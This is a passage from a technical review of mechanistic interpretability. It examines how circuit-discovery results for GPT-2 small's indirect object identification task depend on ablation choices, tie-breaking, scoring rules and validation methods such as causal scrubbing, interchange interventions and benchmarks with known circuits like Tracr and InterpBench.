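
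### Do the claim categories inflate the disagreement?

The headline disagreement rate depends on how many categories there are. If analyses were spread evenly over nine claims, 89% of pairs would disagree, compared with 50% for two claims. Moving the boundaries between the size categories matters less. Mahale tried ten alternative categorizations, and the rate stayed between 70% and 77% in the nine that kept size in the claim.

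Circuit size matters far more, since the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41% of analyses, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28%. Every circuit of 5,000 edges or more received the first claim, and these circuits account for most of the analyses that did. Mahale calls the two claims contradictory, but a circuit with nearly a third of the model's edges and one with 10 edges can both be correct, if the 10 are the strongest edges and happen to lie in late layers. Many of the disagreements included in the 73.2% are therefore about how much of the model an analyst chose to include, rather than where the behaviour is.

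The rate of 27.1% avoids this problem but has a smaller one, because it averages over all sizes, including the largest circuits, which always agreed. At each size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. So the categories inflate the headline figure, but disagreement remains substantial among the small circuits that researchers usually publish.

Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that about 47% of pairs differed so much in size that their overlap could not have exceeded 4%, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

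Mahale also checked whether the circuits might be different versions of one mechanism. If so, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them don't work, so it doesn't show that they are rival explanations. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. A comparison restricted to circuits that pass a faithfulness test would be more informative.

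The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M.

### How tie-breaking can create agreement

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They compared the circuits of an ordinary version with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero.

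When Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each model, the two lists overlapped strongly. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in the same fixed way for both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Suppose 20 heads tie for ten places in both models. If the lowest-numbered heads are chosen, both lists contain the same ten, for an overlap of 100%. If the heads are chosen at random, the lists share about five, for an overlap of roughly 33%. The difference comes entirely from the numbering.

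Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was low from the start and sometimes close to that of a random baseline. Whether two models appeared to share a circuit could therefore depend on the level of comparison and the rule for ties. Comparisons of circuit size were more stable, because the ranking of training conditions by size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction.

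### Several circuits that fit equally well

Two researchers who use all possible prompts and agree on every setting could still end up with different explanations if more than one satisfies their criteria. This is the same identifiability problem as with the S-inhibition heads, which might pass on a name or a position.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They report that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the criteria equally well. They used simple models and tasks, so their study doesn't show how common the problem is in language models.

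Chen and colleagues searched directly for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. Like Edge Pruning, their method learns which edges to keep. It rewards circuits that do the task with few edges and whose removal disables the model. Edges outside the circuit contribute zero, so the circuit has to work without the rest of the model. After finding one circuit, the method searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

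| IOI circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%. They conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation.

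The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Removing circuit A leaves 93% of circuit B's edges in place. If B did the task independently, the model should still give the right answer, but its accuracy drops to about chance. Either B works only when most of the model is switched off, or the few edges that A and B share are essential to both.

Other results in the paper favour the second explanation, at least for IOI. Chen and colleagues compared circuits from repeated searches and narrowed their common edges down to three, which run from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. These three edges alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing them from the earlier circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and circuits from new searches that excluded them never exceeded 80%. Two circuits with an overlap of 4% can therefore depend on the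 same three edges.

Chen and colleagues reply that the core is not essential once the task is split by name order. Searches on ABBA prompts alone, or on BABA prompts alone, found working circuits that avoided all three edges. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

The three-edge circuit also shows how a rival can do the task by a different mechanism from the model's. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more, and the circuit would favour "Mary". If this is how it works, the circuit succeeds by relying on how often each name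 occurs. In the intact model, the same head mostly attends to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer.

### How strict the test for a rival is

Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches on IOI with a penalty for overlap between circuits. The circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, 20 edges did, so even ordinary searches from different random starting points settled on quite different circuits. But counting only the edges that appear every time is a strict test. If there were 100 important edges and each search had a 90% chance of finding each one, only about 12 would appear in all 20 circuits.

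The measure of success matters as well. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with Edge Pruning, once asking only for the right name and once asking the circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary:

| What the IOI circuit has to match | Average edges | Lowest overlap between two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The right name | 320 | 6.4% |
| The full probability distribution | 499 | 34.0% |

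Chen and colleagues interpret the higher overlap as a side effect of matching outputs that are irrelevant to the task. The overlap may instead be higher because a stricter test eliminates many of the rivals. A circuit that only has to match GPT-2 small's choice between two names is under very few constraints, so many subsets of the 32,491 edges can meet them. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, would be stricter still, but Chen and colleagues did not apply it to their pairs.

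They also give a mathematical reason to expect rivals. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, many different sets of edges will add up to almost the same total. For example, with contributions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 all add up to 7 but share no members. The number of possible sets grows so fast with the size of the model that near-matches become unavoidable. A circuit also doesn't need to match the total exactly, since "Mary" has the higher logit as long as the difference stays positive.

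The argument assumes that contributions add up, which is only approximately true of a neural network. It also concerns which sets of edges could produce the answer if the others were removed, whereas in the intact model all six contributions in the example are present and total 21. If the model always uses the three pairs together, calling them separate mechanisms would be misleading. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against calling any one sparse circuit *the* IOI circuit than for several independent circuits.

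### Agreement about types of heads

One reply to all these results is that edges and individual heads are the wrong things to compare. Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied how circuits change during training and between models of different sizes. According to Sheng and Fu's summary of the findings, the algorithm and the types of components can persist even when the individual heads that fill each role change. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an analysis finds head 0.1 or head 0.10, as long as it finds a duplicate token head.

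The reply works best when the disagreement comes from different samples of prompts. If either of two similar edges could take the last place in a circuit, the choice between them often won't affect the description of what the circuit does. The reply could also answer Wu and colleagues if the circuits for their two groups of templates contain the same types of heads, but edge overlap alone can't show whether they do.

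Tigges and colleagues compared stages of training and model sizes, so their findings don't show that two analysts with different settings would agree about one model. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. If two analyses find circuits of the same size, but one circuit is mostly in early layers and the other is mostly in late layers, they have probably found different types of heads or different stages of the process.

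Some rival circuits also contain different types of components. The three-edge circuit has no S-inhibition heads or ordinary name movers, and its only head normally works against the right answer. Describing this circuit by component type makes its conflict with Wang and colleagues' account more obvious.

Coarser descriptions also make agreement by chance more likely, so agreement needs to be compared with a chance baseline, just as faithfulness scores do. In Mahale's scheme, random circuits of 1,000 edges or more all received the same claim, so two analysts' agreement on that claim would not be evidence that either had found anything.

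## Does the circuit carry out the algorithm attributed to it

Even if every analysis of GPT-2 small found the same 26 heads for indirect object identification (IOI), we would still need separate evidence that these heads find the names, suppress the repeated one and copy the other. A faithfulness test runs the heads without using any description of what they do, so swapping the labels of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads would not change the score.

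### Checks on individual heads

Wang and colleagues tested most of their labels separately. A name mover should attend to a name and raise that name's logit. On IOI sentences, the three name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. The more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 sentences.

The copy score tests whether a head copies names, regardless of where it attends. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output weights, and converted the result into logits. These are the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign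 of the weights reversed, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%.

The copy score is strong evidence that the name movers' label fits them, because a head that didn't copy names would hardly ever put the right one in the top five of about 50,000 tokens. It is weaker evidence that the label fits only these heads, because as many as 30 of the model's 144 heads could score 95% while the average stayed just under 20%. The score also doesn't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John".

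The S-inhibition heads supposedly keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To find out whether these heads pass on the repeated name or its position, they built inputs that kept one signal and reversed the other. Both signals affected the name movers' attention, and position had the larger effect. Together they accounted for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

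The position signal comes from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in a different place. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The earlier heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and very little information about the name itself.

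The evidence for the labels is uneven, and Wang and colleagues list several checks that they left out for lack of time:

| Class | Evidence for the label | Not tested or not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copy score, attention to "Mary" | – |
| S-inhibition | Effect on the name movers' attention, tests of the two signals | Why they attend to the second "John" |
| Duplicate token | Attention to repeated tokens in random text | Whether their weights detect a match and copy its position |
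| Induction | Attention and copying in repeated random text, for two heads | How their output comes to work as a pointer |

The induction heads are the clearest case of a label that doesn't fully describe what a component does in the circuit. Researchers first identified such heads by their ability to continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, they help indicate where "John" appeared earlier.

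### Causal scrubbing

Each of these checks covers one class of heads. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once, by replacing every activation that the explanation treats as replaceable. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and the IOI study also came from there. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the explanation as a graph, and match each of its nodes to a part of the model.
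2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part in the graph, pick a random sentence on which the matching node has the same value as on the original sentence, and use the part's activation from there.
3. For inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant, use activations from a sentence picked at random without any condition.
4. Repeat this for the parts that feed into each part, back to the tokens.
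5. Average the model's performance over many such runs.

Ordinary resample ablation is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the explanation is only that some part doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations of the parts that do matter, to test what they represent.

For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only a position, their output on the original Mary and John sentence should be interchangeable with their output on any sentence of the same template that repeats its second name. If they pass on only a name, that output should be interchangeable with their output on any sentence that repeats "John", wherever "John" first appears.

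| Hypothesis | A replacement sentence it allows | Result if the heads pass on only position | Result if they pass on only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" | "Mary" stays ahead | The signal is to avoid "Bob", who isn't in the original sentence, so "Mary" loses its lead |
| Name | "When John and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The signal is to avoid the first name, so the model favours "John" | "Mary" stays ahead |

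Wang and colleagues' results imply that neither hypothesis should pass perfectly. Swapping under the position hypothesis removes the weaker name signal, so much, but not all, of the preference for "Mary" should remain.

The full procedure would then continue backwards. The S-inhibition heads' output on the Alice and Bob sentence depends on the duplicate token heads, and those heads' activations could come from yet another sentence with the same position. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

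### What a scrubbing score means

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model performs as well as the intact one, and 0% is the performance after randomly shuffling the right answers. The explanation included a basic claim about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and two further claims about how those heads get it. The score was 88% when the basic claim was tested with one of the further claims, 84% with the other, and 72% with both.

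The most detailed explanation scored lowest because a more specific explanation allows more replacements, and each replacement is another chance for the explanation to be wrong. An explanation with no specific claims allows no damaging replacements and scores close to 100%. A scrubbing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the explanation is.

A second experiment tested an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. The textbook account, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research then extended the account, for example by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the score rose to 86%. The improvement is useful, but anyone who revises an explanation until the score rises should test the final version on new data.

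A causal scrubbing score depends only on which inputs an explanation groups together, so even a perfect score can't distinguish between two explanations that group them identically. In every ordinary IOI sentence, the repeated name is also the giver, so the explanation that a head detects repetition would get the same score as the explanation that it detects the giver. Distinguishing them requires sentences in which the repeated name is not the giver.

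Omissions can also raise the score. If an explanation leaves out the negative name movers, scrubbing can remove their suppression of "Mary", and the gain can hide a loss elsewhere. Random replacement may also remove harmful interference between two parts whose outputs are correlated, because drawing the outputs from different inputs reduces the variance of their sum. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this would change the score most.

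One of the method's developers wrote about its scores in a comment on the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This developer would have taken a score of 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but couldn't tell whether explanations with much lower scores were mostly right with minor gaps or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the post and the IOI study, later called the method's results on IOI mediocre. He thinks few researchers have adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it has worked fairly well on very small models, including one trained to do modular arithmetic.

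### Swaps that should change the answer

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter changes one variable in the proposed algorithm and the matching activation in the model, then checks whether the two give the same answer. This replacement should change the answer in a particular way, whereas the replacements in causal scrubbing should leave the behaviour unchanged.

For example, the experimenter can run the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", copy the S-inhibition heads' output, and paste it into the Mary and John run. This changes the position to avoid from the second name to the first. If the algorithm works by position, the model's answer should switch from "Mary" to "John". If the heads did nothing relevant, the model would still answer "Mary", and if they passed on only a name, the signal to avoid "Alice" would not favor "John" over "Mary".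 A consistent switch would therefore be good evidence against both alternatives.

How much a switch in the model's answer shows depends on the choice of second sentence. He and colleagues' IOI trials, which certified three S-inhibition heads, were interventions of this type. But their second sentence repeated "Mary" instead of "John", which changed both the repeated name and its position. The switch therefore showed that the heads carry information about which name to avoid, but not whether that information is the name itself or its position.

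A commenter on the causal scrubbing post first saw the two methods as different implementations of the same idea, but later concluded that the kinds of swap differ more than they had thought, because causal scrubbing never compares the model with the algorithm's answer. They still found it plausible that the two methods would mostly accept and reject the same explanations.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory behind interchange interventions, in which a good explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's details. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that, in practice, researchers have to choose which matches between algorithm and model to test. If they test the wrong ones, they can miss a structure that is there.

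*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes axioms that an explanation should satisfy at least approximately. The idea is adapted from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs. The equivalence axioms require that the model's activations after a step, when translated into human terms, match the value the explanation gives for that step. The replaceability axioms require that the model's final answer stay the same when the explanation's value is translated back into activations and inserted into the model. Both kinds of axiom apply to single steps and to the whole sequence of steps up to a given point, so small errors that build up can still count against an explanation.

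For the S-inhibition heads, this would mean reading "second name" from their output, then constructing an artificial "second name" signal that works as well as the real one. The axioms require more than causal scrubbing, which only reuses activations the model has produced. They also require the researcher to supply the translation in both directions, so a failure may come from the translation rather than the algorithm.

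### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

Researchers can also test a proposed algorithm on sentences they did not use to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues' algorithm removes every repeated name, so it should make more errors when "Mary" is repeated as well as "John". They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

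The result supports the idea that the model relies on repetition, but it doesn't fit the algorithm as stated. With both names removed, the model should have had no basis for choosing, so it should have been right about half the time, but it was right on 76.6% of the passages. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts add one more mention of "Mary", for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and their TripleIO prompts add two. They used 200 prompts of each type.

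| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit still produced "Mary" with almost perfect accuracy on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it gives no answer. It did better than the full model, which favored "Mary" less with each extra mention. Most of the circuit's heads attended to much the same tokens as before.

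Nainani and colleagues traced the result to the way researchers test the circuit, and named the effect S2 hacking. S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". The duplicate token and induction heads belong to the circuit only at S2, so the test ablates them everywhere else. A DoubleIO prompt also repeats "Mary", but the heads that would detect the repetition are ablated at the second "Mary". The circuit therefore suppresses only "John" and outputs "Mary".

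S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The experimenter must know which name is wrong to keep the heads active at the second "John" and ablate them at the second "Mary", so the circuit's definition contains part of the answer. Ordinary sentences don't have this problem, because only one name occurs twice. Consistent with this, Nainani and colleagues found S2 hacking only on the new prompts.

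Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits contained all the heads of the original, and their edges overlapped with the original ones by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The added edges came from the extra words. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads the model uses. But the algorithm "remove the repeated name" doesn't explain how, in the full model, the same heads still mostly favour the right name when they receive information about two repeated names.

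### Circuits from one wording tested on another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* seems to contradict this. It reports circuits for seven variants of IOI, each made up of the top 5% of the model's edges as ranked by EAP-IG. It also tests each circuit on sentences from other variants, and counts a transfer as failed if the circuit scores clearly lower than the one discovered on those sentences. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Six transferred in one direction, and one in neither.

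One variant, called filler, is almost identical to DoubleIO, except that the inserted words are "Mary was talking on the phone". Another replaces the names with letters, so that "Person X" gives a drink to "Person Y". The paper also reports some tests repeated with edge activation patching, a slower method that ablates each edge directly. On the paper's faithfulness scale, a circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 matches a model with everything ablated.

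| Test sentences | Source of the circuit | EAP-IG | Edge activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | Filler | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | Letters | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Filler | Filler | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Filler | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Letters | Letters | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Letters | Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The two papers' results on filler sentences agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. The ordinary circuit works at least as well on filler sentences as the filler circuit does. With EAP-IG, transfer fails only from filler to ordinary sentences, where the filler circuit scores 0.55 and the ordinary circuit 0.73. But the filler circuit scores only 0.56 on its own sentences, so it is weak on both kinds and its score barely drops on ordinary ones. With edge activation patching, the circuits transfer in both directions.

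The test for failed transfers also doesn't account for chance in circuit discovery, because its margin of error comes from resampling the test sentences while the circuits stay fixed. The EAP-IG circuit discovered on BABA sentences scored 0.89 on filler sentences, while the circuit discovered on filler sentences scored only 0.56 on them. A gap between two circuits' scores can therefore mean that the search worked better on one set of prompts, even if the model does the same thing on both.

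By contrast, circuits lose a good deal of faithfulness when transferred between names and letters, in either direction and whichever discovery method the researchers use. The EAP-IG circuits for names and letters have an edge overlap of only 30%, compared with 58% for circuits from two halves of the same variant and 52% to 57% between the ordinary, filler and three-person variants. Nainani and colleagues did not test letters. Both papers are consistent with a model that uses much the same heads when a sentence about two named people gets longer, and partly different connections when letters replace the names.

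The two papers also tested their circuits differently. The circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, with no restriction on token positions. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which repeated name the heads may respond to, so S2 hacking can't arise in the same way. On filler sentences, the ordinary circuits score at or below the full model, whereas the 26 heads exceeded its score by 29%.

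Even a circuit that works on every variant may not carry out a single algorithm. The same paper mixed IOI sentences with repeated lists of names, which the model has to continue. A circuit discovered on the lists alone had a faithfulness score of −0.47 on IOI, worse than no circuit, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the lists. A circuit of the same size discovered on a half-and-half mixture scored 0.63 on both. It took 39% of its edges only from the IOI circuit, 32% only from the list circuit, and 27% from both. The mixture circuit therefore contains two largely separate mechanisms, which can't be detected from its faithfulness score.

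### The model's mistakes

On ordinary IOI sentences the stated algorithm is never wrong, because exactly one name is repeated. GPT-2 small is wrong on about 0.9% of them, and the 26-head circuit reproduces few of these errors, as Zhang and colleagues found. Circuits that algorithms had found by matching the model's full output probabilities did not necessarily do better:

| Circuit | Correct answers matched (mean ablation) | Errors matched (mean ablation) | Correct answers matched (resample ablation) | Errors matched (resample ablation) |
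|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Agreement on the model's errors has to be read together with agreement on its correct answers, because a circuit that chose between the two names at random would match half of each. A circuit that matches only 15% of the errors chooses the correct name on the other 85% of the sentences where the model fails. Under resample ablation, the 26 heads match more errors, but they also choose the wrong name on 8.8% of the sentences that the model gets right.

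Giving errors more weight in the discovery algorithm helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, the share of errors that the circuit matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of correct answers it matched fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding heads to the original circuit worked better. A search over heads and token positions selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the number of places where the circuit is active. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reached between 17% and 41% agreement on errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, until it matched the same share of correct answers, reached 20%. The selected heads therefore carry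 information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of this information to the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, they replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object seems to influence how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues did not determine which property of the word is responsible.

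A smaller group of errors involves the correct name. Restoring five first-layer heads at "Mary" makes the name movers retrieve that name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Changing the name movers' keys at "Mary" alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while the same change at the other positions reproduced none.

These results give little reason to change the labels of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Patching only the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The algorithm leaves out the influence of the object, which should be irrelevant to who receives it. This influence is rarely strong enough to change the answer, so it has little effect on an average over ordinary sentences.

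### Why success rates differ

GPT-2 small gets IOI right 99.3% of the time according to Wang and colleagues, but other published figures are much lower. Most of the difference comes from the sentences:

| Study | Sentences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.1% |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Ordinary, ABBA order | 98.8% |
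| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Passive ("John was given drink by") | 94.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Extra mention of "Mary" | 76.6% |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Filler | 68.4% |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Three people | 60.8% |

In the three-person sentences, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and then John and Mary give something to the third person. The model has to avoid two repeated names to answer "Sam". If only the three names count as possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time instead of 50%, so 60.8% is further above chance than it appears when compared with the other figures.

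The same outputs can also give very different success rates depending on how they are scored. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. compare the right name only with the other name, while *Certified Circuits* uses a stricter rule that compares it with the whole vocabulary.

Some reported percentages measure something other than the share of sentences the model gets right. Nainani and colleagues give about 89% for the full model on DoubleIO prompts, well above the 68.4% for the nearly identical filler sentences. A logit difference of 2.1 between two names converts to a probability of 89%, so their figure appears to describe the model's average confidence. On ordinary sentences, a logit difference of 3.56 converts to 97%, although the model gets 99.3% of them right.

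A lower success rate also affects faithfulness, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was nearly the same on TripleIO prompts (3.17) as on ordinary ones (3.12). Faithfulness rose from 90% to 259% almost entirely because the full model's logit difference fell.

The conditions behind a paper's reported success rate therefore indicate how far its circuit claim extends. The 99.3% rate comes from sentences with two names, one of them repeated, and a scoring rule that compares only those two names. An explanation tested under those conditions can account for how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not for why it produces a name at all. The claim that "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing repeated names" is much broader, because it also covers the filler sentences, where removing repeated names leaves no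 answer but the model still finds the right one about two-thirds of the time.

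## Testing the measures on models whose circuits are known

The 26-head IOI circuit scores well on some measures and badly on others. Either the circuit or the measures could be flawed, and experiments on GPT-2 small can't show which, because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

Researchers can test a measure of circuit evidence on models built to contain a particular circuit. Doctors do something similar before relying on a new diagnostic test. They try it on people whose condition they already know, and count how many of the sick it detects and how many of the healthy it wrongly flags. Models with known circuits also help estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that a true circuit would get a given score.

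### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each token's value separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers values from other tokens becomes an attention head. The compiler converts each operation into a block of weights, arranges the blocks in layers so that each runs after those it depends on, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

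One example program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, the first MLP marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. A head in the second layer then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The synthetic proportion circuit that passed Shi and colleagues' tests performs the same task.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original model used a separate dimension for each position. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the compressed model.

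### Training a network around a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start from a circuit and train a network to follow it. Their benchmark has 86 small models, of which 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit.

The training applies interchange interventions to both the program and the network, and adjusts the network until their outputs agree. This doesn't check the parts of the network outside the circuit. Suppose one part of a network is meant to compute 3x + 2, while two other parts add x and subtract x. Replacing the first part's value always gives the expected output, so the training doesn't correct the other two parts, even though they also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the values of parts outside the circuit and penalise the network if its output changes.

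In the 16 models studied most closely, replacing a part outside the circuit with its output on another input usually changed no answers, and never changed more than 9% of them. But in one model, zeroing the median part outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. The training allows such parts to add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes.

Even the correct circuit can fail a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 0% and 53%, although 84% of the answers on the task with 0% accuracy were off by less than 0.25. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems. One possible reason for the low scores is that training replaced only one part outside the circuit at a time, so these parts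 could still compensate for one another. For 69 later models, the researchers replaced a random half of the outside parts together to discourage this.

### Counting right and wrong edges

With a reference circuit, researchers can score a discovery algorithm by two rates:

true positive rate = circuit edges the algorithm found ÷ all edges in the circuit

false positive rate = other edges the algorithm included ÷ all edges outside the circuit

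Suppose a model has 100 edges, 10 of them in the circuit, and an algorithm returns 12 edges:

| | In the circuit | Outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 8 | 4 |
| Not returned | 2 | 86 |

The true positive rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 4 ÷ 90, or 4.4%. Even with this low false positive rate, 4 of the 12 returned edges, or a third, are wrong. In a model with GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and a circuit of 1,000, the same rates would give 800 correct edges and about 1,400 wrong ones. This happens because edges outside the circuit far outnumber those inside it, just as healthy people far outnumber sick people in screening for a rare disease.

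Most algorithms can return larger or smaller circuits, depending on a cut-off. A looser cut-off includes more of the circuit's edges but also more wrong ones. Researchers often plot the fraction of correct edges included against the fraction of wrong edges included, across all cut-offs, and report the area under the curve. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

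By this measure, ACDC did clearly better on the 16 models (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep. In earlier comparisons, which covered fewer tasks and relied mostly on circuits found by hand, the two did about equally well. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG (p ≈ 0.10) and concluded that EAP-IG is as good, but a comparison on 16 models can easily miss a real difference.

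### An edge that belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation

Knowing the program doesn't always determine which edges are in the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with X-Proportion, the Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x". One of its edges runs directly from the input to the attention head. The head uses this edge only to get each token's position, which it needs in order to average over the right tokens.

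The third token's position information is the same in every input, and so is that of every other token. Resample ablation therefore replaces this information with an identical copy, and the model works as before, so the edge carrying it is not in the circuit under this method. The edge is in the circuit under zero ablation, which removes the information.

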